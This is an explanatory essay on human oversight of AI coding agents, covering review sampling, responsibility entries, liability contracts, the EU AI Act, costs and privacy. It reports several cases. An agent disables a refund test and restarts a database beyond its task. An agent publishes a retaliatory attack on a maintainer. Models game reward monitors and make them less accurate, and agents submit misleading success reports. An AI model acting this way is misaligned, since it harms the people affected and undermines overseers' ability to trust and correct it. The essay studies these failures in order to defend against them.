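Agents rarely reviewed agent-written code in that sample, and in 94% of the 928 conversations where they did, an agent was reviewing its own work. Self-review has the same weakness as an agent testing its own repair, and there is also some evidence that models favor their own work. The research group Epoch AI gave recent models tasks from its own work and reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) that the models preferred their own output to better human work. Those tasks were not code reviews, so the finding is a reason for caution, not an estimate of how many faults a model would miss in its own code.

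Ines's company could still use agents to decide which runs people should read. The reviewing agent should use a different model from the one that did the work, and it should have something to check the change against, such as last month's invoices or the company's pricing rules. Both engineers at Manji's startup said review mattered when it tested a change against something outside the diff. An agent's objection can send a run to a person, but its approval shouldn't exempt a run from the other rules or random selection.

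### A weekly budget for 200 runs

Suppose the company can afford 25 hours of review a week, on top of whatever look each developer takes at their own agent's work. It might divide the time like this:

| Runs | How the company chooses them | What happens | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 200 | – | Software applies the rules and blocks the merge if a test is off or the record is incomplete | 0 |
| 10 | Effects that are hard to undo or reach many customers | Someone who knows that code completes the whole review sheet, at an hour each | 10 |
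| 30 | A warning sign, an objection from a reviewing agent, or something new | A second developer checks the rows in question, at 12 minutes each | 6 |
| 20 | At random from the other 160 | A second developer completes the sheet, at 15 minutes each, since most of these runs are simple | 5 |
| 1 of those 20 | At random | Someone reads the full trajectory for anything the record missed | 1.5 |
| 2 extra | Copies of old runs with known faults | Reviewers receive them unannounced among the random ones | 0.5 |
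| – | – | Someone searches the stored runs for faults that reviewers found that week | 2 |

The numbers are invented. A company whose agents mostly edit internal documents could spend much less on review. The overnight run would be among the first ten because it changes what customers pay, and the switched-off test would have blocked the merge anyway.

This leaves 140 runs a week that no second person reads. The 20 random reviews help show whether that is acceptable, so software should select those runs after they finish, and the company should calculate its fault rate for unflagged runs from these reviews alone. Including the flagged runs would make agents look worse than they usually are.

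The runs with known faults measure what share of faults reviewers catch. The higher that share, the stronger the evidence from a week in which reviewers find no faults. Jarmak notes that natural faults are not enough for this measurement, because a sample of 100 runs might contain only two, and missing one would change the measured catch rate by 50 percentage points. With two planted faults a week, the company would have 20 after ten weeks, and each miss would change the rate by five points. Reviewers should know that the company plants faults, and the copies containing them must be impossible to merge.

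Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers and taking a second look when someone approves many changes in a row. Rotation takes little effort, but people who understand billing should still review billing changes. Long streaks are harder to interpret, because if 95% of runs deserve approval, a perfect reviewer will approve 20 in a row about 36% of the time. Missed planted faults are therefore a better warning sign than a streak.

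In some weeks, the rules will pick out more than 40 runs. The company should not drop the random reviews to make room, because they are its only check on the rules. It should leave the extra runs unmerged until someone has time to review them, and start fewer new ones if the queue keeps growing.

A company that reviews 20 random runs a week would need 15 weeks to review 299, the number that gives a 95% chance of finding a fault present in 1% of runs. If reviewers catch only a quarter of faults, it would need 60 weeks, and it will probably have changed models by then. The company should write a rule for a serious fault as soon as someone thinks of it.

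## Assigning responsibility and credit

The review sheet ends with a line for the decision-maker's name. Ines can fill it in within seconds, so her company should say what that commits her to. One workable answer is that a person who accepts an agent's work judges it fit for use on the evidence they had, and agrees to answer later questions about it and see that someone repairs any faults. Accepting the work doesn't mean that Ines did it or that she guarantees every line.

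Even so, one name covers too much. If customers receive wrong refunds next month, the cause might be the request, the agent's permissions or a hasty merge, and different people control each of these. Treude (2026), in *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering*, suggests tying responsibility to particular events, such as initiating an action, approving a plan, executing a change and merging it. Nobody then has to work out who was responsible only after a failure. For the overnight run, this gives four entries:

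| Entry | In the overnight run | What that person answers for |
|---|---|---|
| Set the task | Ines, at 18:30 | Whether the request was clear and suitable for an agent |
| Approved the plan | Nobody | Choices that someone could have settled before the work began, such as which plan bears the charge |
| Let the action happen | Whoever allowed the agent to run commands and edit tests | The agent's reach, including the database restart and the disabled test |
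| Accepted the result | Ines, if she merges the change; the finance department, for the pricing choice | Whether the evidence justified putting the change to use |

"Nobody" is the most informative entry in the table, because it shows that a pricing decision went through without a person. The company should not replace it with Ines's name afterwards. The third entry may well name someone who set the permissions months ago and has never heard of this run, but that person, probably unlike Ines, could have prevented the restart. The last entry should include the exact version Ines accepted and the rows of the sheet she checked, because she is responsible for more if she counted last month's charges than if she only read the report.

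Treude proposes the idea as a research direction, and nobody seems to have tested whether separate entries improve anything. They are easy to keep, though, because the harness already records most of the necessary information.

### Whose name goes on the work

In *The Invisible Technician* (1989), the historian Steven Shapin examined what happens when the work of many people appears under one name. Robert Boyle, the seventeenth-century chemist, employed assistants who operated his apparatus, made many of the observations and wrote them down, but his readers learned very little about them. Denis Papin was a partial exception. He ran experiments and wrote up results for one of Boyle's later books, and Boyle acknowledged his help, but the book was still credited to Boyle. Other technicians tended to appear in print when something had gone wrong.

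Shapin explains this more by social standing than by skill. Boyle was a gentleman whose word people trusted, while technicians were paid to follow instructions. Readers could tell from his name on a book that he vouched for the results, and they could easily assume that he had produced them.

The technicians lost credit, and readers lost information about where the results came from. The loss of credit is hard to apply to an agent, because it has no wage or career for credit to advance, and whether it has interests of any kind is an open question. The loss of information applies fully, since an accountant who saw only Ines's name on the change would not know where it came from.

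Credit matters to the people around the agent, as it does in any workplace. A colleague may spend an afternoon on the second search of the billing code, and someone in finance has to settle the pricing question. If only Ines's name is on the change, their work goes unrecorded. Ines could even get credit for writing 41 lines she didn't write and none for checking them. The company can avoid much of this by putting a name next to each completed row of the review sheet.

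A team should also check whether it mentions an agent mainly when something goes wrong, as Robert Boyle did with his technicians. It does this if it writes "Ines fixed the double charge" in a good month and "the agent broke refunds" in a bad one. The second sentence is worse for everyone else because it omits whoever set the permissions and accepted the change.

### Blame without control

A person can also get the blame for a failure they could have done little to prevent. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares such a person to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. A "moral crumple zone" protects the technological system instead, because the nearest person takes the blame.

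One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open, but the operators believed it was shut because a light on the control panel showed only whether the valve had received the signal to close. The operators received much of the early blame. Ines's green tick could mislead her in a similar way, since she could easily take it to mean that the repair works.

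Passi and Singh warn that users of agents could end up in the same position. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, similarly advise against adding people to a chain of delegation merely to absorb liability. Contracts and interviews give some evidence of what happens in practice.

Treude's study compares 14 policy documents for nine AI coding tools, as they stood in February 2026. The documents consistently pair users' rights in the output with responsibility for using it. OpenAI's terms, for example, require users to evaluate output for accuracy, and GitHub's require them to make sure Copilot's suggestions don't break the law. Anthropic's consumer terms cap its total liability at $100 or what the customer paid, whichever is greater. Replit and Cursor require users to cover some of the provider's losses. OpenAI protects business customers against certain claims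 over output, but not if they switched off or ignored the relevant safety features. Treude adds that these duties rarely appear in the products themselves, so a developer may see them only when opening an account.

The contracts put responsibility on the user, which is half of what Elish describes, but they aren't evidence that the user lacked control. Ines's company can restrict what its agents do and refuse any change they propose. The contracts also allocate responsibility between the provider and the customer, which here is probably the company. The company then decides whether to pass the blame on to Ines. Several of the 14 documents are consumer terms, and a business may have negotiated better ones.

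*From Tool to Agent* (Lee, Lee and Mutlu, 2026) provides better evidence about control. It draws on interviews with 16 people in the United States who used AI systems at work, and compares who made each decision with who had to answer for it.

Six participants were doctors whose software suggested diagnoses or flagged abnormalities. The doctors made the final decision and were accountable for it. Five participants worked in banking, where a system approved or refused loans and staff had to explain its decisions. "They're not asking the system why they were denied; they're asking me," one of them said. Another could not explain why the system had approved one of two friends in very similar situations and refused the other. Staff also described bankruptcies that followed natural disasters or medical-insurance problems, but they had few ways to make the system take those circumstances into account.

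The other five worked in settings where the system scheduled staff or recommended decisions, and following it was the default. A recruiting director said that only people who disagreed with a recommendation had to justify themselves to the team.

Lee and colleagues call the bank employees' position "accountability-authority asymmetry". Their interviews confirm that it exists in ordinary work, though having to explain a decision is milder than taking the blame for an accident. The interviews can't show how common this asymmetry is, and none of the systems involved was a background agent. Each arrangement of authority matched one line of work almost exactly, so some of the differences may come from banking or medicine rather than from who held the authority.

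Ines's position partly resembles all three. She can refuse to merge, just as the doctors could overrule their software. When the accountant asks why the new plan bears the charge, she will be more like the bank employees, having to explain a decision without reasons of her own. And if her manager treats every unmerged pull request as a delay, she will have to defend only the ones she holds back.

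### The case for leaving it with the user

There is still a good case for the contracts. Ines and her company choose the task, the permissions and whether to use the result. They also know how they want to bill their own customers, which no provider could know. If the provider had to pay for every bad merge, its customers would have less reason to check, and it would probably charge more or restrict what its agents can do. OpenAI's conditional protection for business customers similarly rewards those who keep the safeguards on.

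Having a named user also prevents long arguments over who was responsible. After a bad merge, the provider can blame the prompt, the developer can blame the model, and the manager can blame the developer. Customers who have lost money need someone who can't refer them to somebody else.

Treude considers the contracts coherent for tools that assist a person who supervises them closely. That becomes less clear as agents carry out longer changes on their own. Holding the user responsible makes sense wherever the user had a real decision to make. If Ines has the review sheet and an hour to complete it, and she merges the change without looking into the refund test, it is fair to hold her responsible for that decision. If the company gives her 20 pull requests and five minutes for each, most of the responsibility belongs to whoever set that quota.

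Passi and Singh recommend that organisations assign oversight only when they also provide the time, training, authority and expertise it needs. To apply this, the company should check, before writing a name in any of the four entries, that the person could have said no and had enough information to know that they should. If either condition wasn't met, the entry should name whoever arranged the work that way.

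### When nobody can find the user

Responsibility can stay with the user only if somebody can find the user. Scott Shambaugh describes a well-documented failure in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), a series of posts on The Shamblog. Shambaugh is a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a Python charting library with about 130 million downloads a month. The project requires a person who can demonstrate that they understand any new code. In February 2026, an AI agent calling itself MJ Rathbun opened a pull request, and Shambaugh closed it.

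The agent responded by publishing a roughly 1,100-word attack on his character. It had researched his past contributions and personal information, and accused him of prejudice and of protecting his territory. Nobody knew who was running it. Its public activity on GitHub, the site that hosts the project, ran continuously for 59 hours, and the attack came eight hours in. The Shamblog treats this as good evidence that the agent was working autonomously at the time, though the record can't show whether someone had told it to retaliate.

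The operator came forward anonymously in mid-February, The Decoder reported in *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. They described a "social experiment" in which the agent was to find and fix bugs in scientific software. When it told them about comments on its pull requests, they usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". They denied ordering the attack or reading it beforehand. They left the agent running for six days after the attack. They had switched between models from several providers, so no single company could see everything the agent did.

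Some of this relies on claims by someone nobody can identify. Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote the attack without its operator's direction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a person was posing as an agent. He argues that the answer changes little for the people such attacks target. The operator's responsibility also depends only partly on the answer. Someone who gives an agent public accounts, tells it to act without asking and doesn't read what it publishes is responsible for those choices, even if they didn't choose the target.

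Finding out who is behind a group of agents can take time, even when it is a large company. In September 2026, *Researchers say OpenAI agents were behind May hacking campaign targeting RubyGems* (Johnson, 2026) reported that OpenAI had confirmed its agents were behind a campaign four months earlier. Researchers said the campaign had flooded RubyGems, a public repository of software packages, with malicious packages.

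### Labels and identifiers

The simplest response is to label work as AI-made. Some coding agents add a line to each change that names the agent as co-author, and OpenAI's terms forbid users from passing off its output as human work. With a label, later readers know to expect the kinds of mistakes agents make, and a company can search for everything an agent wrote. Treude suggests using the origin of a change, along with its risk, to decide how much review it needs.

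But MJ Rathbun already had what amounts to a label. It had a name, its own account and a blog, and Shambaugh knew that he was dealing with an AI agent. He lacked a link from the account to a person, so he calls for rules on identifying agents, tracing their ownership and making operators liable, with platforms having a duty to enforce them.

Tomašev and colleagues propose a technical version, in which every agent and every person has an identifier and signs messages with it. A permanent record then shows who delegated what to whom. A signature proves that a message came from the holder of a particular key, but not that a person read it. An agent that can use a person's key can also sign in their name, much as the agent at Manji's startup approved changes from the technical lead's account.

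Ines's company can solve most of this internally. It should give each agent its own account, record which employee is responsible for that account, and block agents from the accounts people use to approve changes. The record would then show that the agent made the overnight change and Ines accepted it.

Responsibility is harder to assign on the open internet. A platform could ask for an operator's identity when someone registers an agent and disclose it only after a serious complaint, which would protect people with good reasons to stay anonymous. But operators who expect trouble can present their agents as people. Shambaugh points out that no central company can shut down agents like this one, because they run on free software already installed on hundreds of thousands of personal computers.

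### When several agents share the work

Responsibility can also be lost within a team of agents, even when everyone knows who operates it. In *AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that, across 12 tasks, teams of agents met business goals better than single agents but behaved less as their developers intended. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) investigated why in *Aligning AI Teams*.

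In one task, agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000. No program could do both with these patients, so the agents had to choose how much safety to give up. In some runs, a single agent did the whole job, while in others a project manager agent divided it among eight coding agents. The researchers usually ran each arrangement about 30 times with each of five Claude models.

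With the most capable model, Mythos Preview, the team's program had a sepsis detection rate about 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's program. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two. But more capable models don't always have larger gaps. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points.

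Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis result to diffusion of responsibility, which psychologists have observed in bystanders who each wait for someone else to help. Agents in teams were less likely to test the whole program on real data. When they found that it was missing sepsis cases, they more often left the problem alone because it was outside their own part of the work.

The researchers tried several remedies. On the sepsis task, having agents review each other's work didn't close the gap, and neither did telling every coder that it was personally responsible for safety. Appointing one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any file, worked much better, though results varied across models. The most reliable remedy combined a safety lead with a document in which the project manager set out what safety required.

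The researchers compared each arrangement with the ordinary team to find out how much diffusion of responsibility explained these results. They then repeated the comparison, controlling for whether any agent had tested the whole program, noticed harm and tried to fix it.

| Arrangement | Extra sepsis cases caught, in percentage points | After allowing for testing, noticing and fixing |
|---|---|---|
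| Single agent | 24.1 | 3.9 |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 | 3.2 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 6.4 |
| Team with a safety document | 15.2 | 14.4 |
| Team with both lead and document | 31.8 | 12.0 |

Most of the safety lead's advantage disappears in the last column, which suggests that the lead helped by getting agents to test the program and act on what they found. The document's advantage hardly changes, so the document probably made agents more cautious in their own parts of the program.

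This is fairly good evidence for the sepsis task, with some weaknesses. A comparison of this kind can't prove that the three behaviours caused the difference. The researchers also told a language model how each run had turned out before it looked for the behaviours in the transcripts. This may have influenced its judgments, even though it had to quote evidence. In the news task, the behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one of the five models. All the models were Anthropic's.

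The overnight run had only two agents, but something similar may have happened when the first one accepted the subagent's list without asking about the search. It seems worth trying a standing instruction that makes one agent responsible for the whole repair and lets it question and redo a subagent's work. That agent still can't replace Ines in the fourth entry, because it can't compensate a customer or explain itself to the accountant three months later.

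Responsibility is even harder to assign when subagents come from other companies. Anita Srinivasan (2026), in a post for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, argues that emerging liability rules for AI agents are written as if each system were a single agent, while real systems increasingly pass subtasks to agents built by different companies. Tomašev and colleagues propose that each agent answer to the one above it for everything it delegates. At set points in a long chain, which they call "liability firebreaks", an agent would have to either accept full liability for everything further down or stop and ask a person for renewed authority. If the agent accepts liability, presumably some company would have to pay for any harm. Ines's company can already build the other option, a checkpoint where the agent stops and asks.

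### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act (2024) makes some of this law, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. Four of its articles concern records and human oversight. The Act defines a provider as a person or organization that develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A deployer is one that uses the system at work.

| Article | Who must act | What it requires |
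|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | The system can automatically record events that help people identify risks and monitor how it works |
| 14 | Provider | People can oversee the system effectively: they can understand its limits, stay alert to relying on it too much, override its output and stop it |
| 19 | Provider | It keeps the automatic logs under its control for at least six months, unless other law says otherwise |
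| 26 | Deployer | It assigns oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, monitors the system, and keeps the logs under its control for at least six months, unless other law says otherwise |

These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems for listed uses, which include hiring, access to education and judging creditworthiness. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already need safety approval, such as many medical devices.

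Repairing billing code for a subscription business doesn't make an agent high-risk, so the overnight run probably falls outside all four articles. A system that refuses loans to individuals, like the one the bank employees had to explain, would generally fall within them if a bank used it in the EU. The bank would then have to give the people who oversee the system real authority, which those employees lacked, though these people wouldn't necessarily include the employee who deals with the customer.

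Logs kept for six months would still be available when the accountant asks the question after three months. But Article 12 requires a record of relevant events, which could be much less than a full trajectory, and it generally doesn't require the log to name whoever approved a plan or accepted a result. The main exception is for systems that use faces or other biometric data to identify people at a distance. Their logs must also identify the people who verified each match.

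## What oversight costs and whom it exposes

Ines's company now has a stored record, a review sheet, a weekly review budget and a name attached to each decision. All of these take staff time, and the record shows what the staff did as well as the agents.

### The work that oversight adds

Comparisons between agents and people often leave out the time someone would spend checking the agent's work. Wang and colleagues gave the same tasks to both and found that agents took 88.3% less time on the tasks that both completed. The human workers charged an average of $24.79 per task, while an open-source agent cost $0.94 or $2.39, depending on the model. These figures exclude checking, which the researchers say may still be necessary.

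*The Fabricated Front* (Van Nuenen, Sachdeva and Chopra, 2026) calls this extra work "invisible upkeep". When people use AI for their writing, for example, some of the effort they save on drafting goes into prompting, checking and repairing. Nardi described how organisations tend to overlook such work when they restructure, and so allot no time or staff to it. The manager's chart at Ines's company counts merged pull requests but leaves out the mornings spent on review sheets. The company would make the same mistake if it cut its development team because agents now write the code.

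Overseeing an agent can take longer than doing the task yourself. One Reddit user in the study by Mittal and colleagues reported "babysitting" an agent so closely that the work took several times longer than it would have without the agent. One complaint doesn't show that this is common, but a company that measures only the agent's running time wouldn't know if it was happening.

### Costing one run

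Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, OpenAI's collection of professional tasks from 44 occupations, calculated how much review reduces the time saved. They assumed that an expert reviews the model's result and redoes the whole task if the result isn't good enough:

expected time = M + R + (1 − w) × H

M is the model's working time, R is the review time and H is the time the expert would need without the model. w is the share of results that graders preferred to an expert's own work, used as a proxy for the share good enough to use. For GPT-5, now an old model, this gives about 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes, compared with 404 by hand. GPT-5 produced its results 90 times faster than an expert, but the whole process was only 1.12 times faster. With the older GPT-4o, the process was slower than working without a model.

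A better model produces more usable results, but someone still has to review them. Even if every result were good enough, the process would take 113.5 minutes, including 109 for review, making it about 3.6 times faster than an expert. Everyday review may be quicker, since the 109 minutes is the time graders took, and repairing a result usually takes less time than starting again. On the other hand, the formula assumes that reviewers never miss a bad result.

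*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) also accounts for missed faults. It compares a complete workflow with AI to one without, measuring staff time and the share of finished results that contain a fault. Dividing the minutes saved per task by the extra faults per task gives a break-even time per fault. If a fault takes longer than that to deal with later, the AI isn't worth using.

Lijo applies this to an experiment with consultants, on a task chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes on average, and 84.5% of them got the right answer. Those who had GPT-4 and an introduction to prompting took 26.2 minutes, but only 60.0% were right. They saved 11.5 minutes each and produced 24.5 more wrong answers per hundred. Using GPT-4 was therefore worthwhile only if a wrong answer did less harm than losing about 47 minutes (11.5 / 0.245).

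The same method works for a task like the overnight run. The figures below are invented. In this example, the agent's first version is faulty in 30% of runs. A quick look finds a third of those faults, and the full review sheet finds five-sixths. Each fault found takes an hour to fix, while a fault that reaches customers takes 20 hours of staff time.

| Staff minutes per run | Ines does it herself | Agent, quick look | Agent, full review sheet |
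|---|---|---|---|
| Instructing the agent | – | 15 | 15 |
| Doing the task | 180 | – | – |
| Reading the report and diff | – | 10 | 15 |
| Checking | – | – | 45 |
| Repairing or re-instructing | – | 6 | 15 |
| **Time before merging** | **180** | **31** | **90** |
| Runs with a fault that reaches customers | 3% | 20% | 5% |
| Dealing with those faults later | 36 | 240 | 60 |
| **Total** | **216** | **271** | **150** |

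The quick look is the worst of the three options when the company counts faults, though it seems the best when it doesn't. The full sheet takes 59 minutes longer per run than the quick look and stops 15 more faults per hundred runs, so it is worth doing if a fault loses the company more than about six and a half hours (59 / 0.15 ≈ 393 minutes). A mistake in an internal document rarely loses that much time, so the quick look would be the right choice there. If Ines could do a task herself in less than 114 minutes, delegating it with a full review would take more time than it saved.

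The table leaves out some shared costs. The weekly budget of 25 hours for 200 runs adds 7.5 minutes to the average run, and someone also has to maintain the records and rules. If Ines waits for an agent during the day, the company should count any time she can't use for other work.

The company should measure these times instead of asking people to estimate them. Lijo notes that developers in a trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, misjudged AI's effect on their own speed by about 40 percentage points. The company should also measure the fault rate. In a small experiment, Lijo told an AI reviewer that 3% of drafts contained a wrong figure, when the true share was 30%. The reviewer checked nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the final briefs contained a wrong figure. When he told it the true rate, none of the briefs did. This was one AI model following costs written into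 its prompt, so it isn't evidence about people. But a company that sets its review time from an optimistic guess could easily check too little as well.

### The curtain experiment

Closer watching can also make the work worse. *The Transparency Paradox* (Bernstein, 2012) studied a factory in southern China, then the world's second largest maker of mobile phones. Managers could see clearly across floors the length of football fields, and whiteboards and computer screens showed each production line's output.

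Three students took jobs on the lines for the first part of the research, and only three managers knew who they were. Their co-workers taught them faster ways of doing the job and told them to stop using them whenever a manager came near, so much of what managers saw was a performance. One student estimated that a shortcut for attaching bar-code stickers was at least four times faster than the official method. A worker who recorded hourly output on a whiteboard always wrote 240, whatever the computer showed.

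Bernstein then ran an experiment on 16 lines, each with a day and a night shift. He had planned to make the work more visible, but changed his mind after an operator said the workers would be much more productive behind curtains. He put two randomly chosen lines, or four shifts, behind curtains for five months. The other 28 shifts carried on as before.

| Defect-free units per hour | Before the curtains | With the curtains up |
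|---|---|---|
| Four shifts behind curtains | 216.0 | 240.0 |
| 28 other shifts | 219.1 | 218.2 |

The curtained shifts gained about 24.9 units an hour relative to the others, or roughly 11.5%. The gain was smaller, about 14.5 units, in an hour-by-hour analysis that allowed for differences between lines. Workers probably didn't improve just because they thought someone was studying them, since output also rose on the night shift, where workers thought the curtains were for something the day shift was doing.

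Operators gave three reasons, which they thought mattered about equally. They could deal with small problems immediately, for instance by moving to help at a bottleneck. They could try a new method before having to defend it to managers. They also lost less time to interruptions and to hiding what they did.

This is good evidence for that factory, because Bernstein chose the lines at random and the improvement lasted for months. But only two lines had curtains, and the explanation relies on what workers said. The curtains hid only the activity, while the computer system still counted output and defects and managers could walk in at any time. In Ouchi's terms, the result was easy to measure, so the factory lost little by watching conduct less. Ines's company can't measure whether the agent chose the right plan to bear the charge, so it has more reason to look at how the agent works.

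### What scoring teaches an agent

There is no reason to expect an agent to work better unobserved, since it doesn't slow down when a manager walks past and doesn't need to be spared embarrassment. But training can produce a gap between what reviewers see and what happens, much as being watched can with human workers.

Reinforcement learning scores a model's attempts at many tasks and makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the score depends on what a reviewer sees, the model can raise it by doing better work or by making the work look better. Suppose the score for a run like Ines's depended on a report that all tests pass. The model would earn the same score for switching off the refund test as for repairing the refund code. Switching off the test is easier, so training would make that behaviour more common.

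Yang and colleagues cite a similar case. Qwen-AgentWorld, a model that predicts what a tool will return, learned to add assurances of success to its predictions. Its scores from an AI judge went up, but its predictions did not become more accurate.

One remedy is to lower a model's score whenever a monitor, a program that looks for cheating, finds some. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) tested simple versions and found that models consistently learned to cheat anyway. They also learned to respond in ways that made the monitors less accurate. These monitors worked less well than simulated ones that were less accurate overall but made random errors. So a monitor's overall accuracy is a poor guide to how well it will work in training, because a model can learn to exploit consistent errors.

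The remedy doesn't always fail. *hacktrace* (2026) warns that training against a monitor changes the behaviour it has to detect, but also cites a 2025 comparison in which a penalty of this kind nearly eliminated the cheating. Together, these findings are fairly strong evidence that training can favour appearances over good work. They don't show how many false work reports in everyday use come from training. Yang and colleagues note that misreporting has grown as a share of the problems developers raise with agents. Training could explain that growth, but so could longer tasks.

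Ines's company chooses between models, though it doesn't train them. If it keeps whichever agent gets the most approvals from reviewers, it may select for convincing reports. It would be safer to compare agents on evidence they can't write themselves, such as last month's invoices or the number of corrections each agent's changes later needed. The company should also keep some checks out of any score it uses to choose an agent or tune its instructions, so that at least those checks stay independent.

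### What logs show about staff and customers

Bernstein's findings apply more directly to the people who use agents. The record of the overnight run contains Ines's request and the time she sent it. A year of such records would show when each developer works, what they don't know, how often they change their minds and how they write when annoyed. *Making Transparency Transparent*, Bernstein's later review of research on observation at work, describes a shift from people observing technology to technology observing people, and logging agents involves both.

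It takes little effort to turn these logs into data about staff. In a study of false reports, Yang and colleagues had a language model label the emotions in developers' messages. It found dissatisfaction in 40.28% of messages about disputed reports and 17.90% of a comparison sample. The researchers used public conversations to study agents, but a manager could run the same analysis on named employees. Nurses had similar fears about the classification of their work. Qin and Cheon place keystroke tracking and screen monitoring in a long history of technical control over workers.

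Customers appear in the logs too, though they never chose to work with an agent. The overnight agent read five of their tickets, and the trajectory includes a copy of their contents. One user in the Reddit study described an agent that replied with real customers' names and reservation times. Only one of the 14 people who rated this kind of exposure had experienced it, although people can easily miss a leak. Limiting which tickets the agent may open also keeps the others out of the log.

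Libby Bishop, in Nardi's summary, points out that "visibility is not always advantageous", and her reasoning helps explain why staff might object even if they have done nothing wrong. She distinguishes two agreements between a worker and an employer. The instrumental agreement covers what the worker will produce and is mostly explicit. The status agreement gives the worker an identity and a connection to colleagues, and it depends on informal talk and some vagueness. When a company tries to make everything explicit, it damages the status agreement and has to rely even more on the instrumental one.

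Many people already hide how they use AI. Van Nuenen and colleagues analysed 1,250 interviews that an AI interviewer conducted about AI at work. They distinguished hiding whose voice or judgment a piece of work contains from hiding the labour behind it, such as the effort or attention someone gave it. For voice and judgment, they counted 464 cases of people creating or allowing concealment and 344 of people resisting it. For labour, the counts were 822 and 50. One software developer "had AI do all the work" while appearing to lead the project.

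A language model did most of the coding, and it agreed with two human coders on whether a form of concealment was present about 83% to 86% of the time. The difference between the two kinds is still too large for coding errors to explain. The participants came from crowdwork platforms and described their own behaviour, so the counts are a rough guide to attitudes and can't show how common concealment is in any particular company.

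Agent logs record much of what these workers preferred to hide. If Ines's manager uses the logs to judge performance, developers may move their awkward questions to private accounts, where the company has no record of them. They may also stop telling the agent what they don't understand, and get worse results. Nobody seems to have tested this with agent logs, but the factory workers did something similar when managers came past.

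### Limits on access, purpose and retention

Van Nuenen and colleagues argue against requiring everyone to disclose everything. They recommend that organisations specify which parts of a person's involvement must stay open to inspection, and to whom. For Ines's company, the rules might look like this:

| Part of the record | Who may open it | For what purpose | How long the company keeps it |
|---|---|---|---|
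| Run details, approvals and changes to tests | Reviewers and auditors | Checking a result or answering a later question about it | Two years |
| Full trajectory, including staff messages | Ines, an assigned reviewer, or an investigator after an incident | Checking the run or finding the cause of a fault | Six months, or until an investigation ends |
| Customer data in tool outputs | An assigned reviewer, if the check requires it | Checking how the agent used the data | Until the review ends, then only the ticket number |
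| Team totals for review time and faults | Managers | Planning staff and budgets | Two years |

The periods are judgment calls, and the law may require different ones. The company should also state that it won't use trajectories to decide pay or promotion, and it should log who opens them. Ines should be able to read the records of her own runs and find out when someone else has read them.

Recording less, as some staff might prefer, would make reviewers rely more on outputs, and *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that reviewing outputs alone doesn't reliably catch agents' errors. It also wouldn't protect anyone after an accident. If refunds go wrong and the trajectory no longer exists, the company may not be able to tell which other runs had the same fault. Without a record, Ines couldn't show that she had asked for a repair and that the agent had switched off the test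 by itself, which would leave her in a moral crumple zone.

It therefore makes sense to record runs fully and restrict who reads them. This protects staff less than not recording would, because a new manager can change the access rules while the data still exists. Deletion dates limit that risk, provided someone outside the development team checks that the company deletes the data on time.

Ines's company could also adopt something like the factory's curtain. Harvard Business Review's *The Transparency Trap* (2014) reports that some organisations have set up zones of privacy within open workplaces. The company could let developers experiment with agents on a disposable copy of the code, with no customer data and no stored conversations. Anything they wanted to merge would have to come from a separate, recorded run. Developers could ask basic questions and try bad ideas in private, while the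 company kept a full record of every change that reached its customers.
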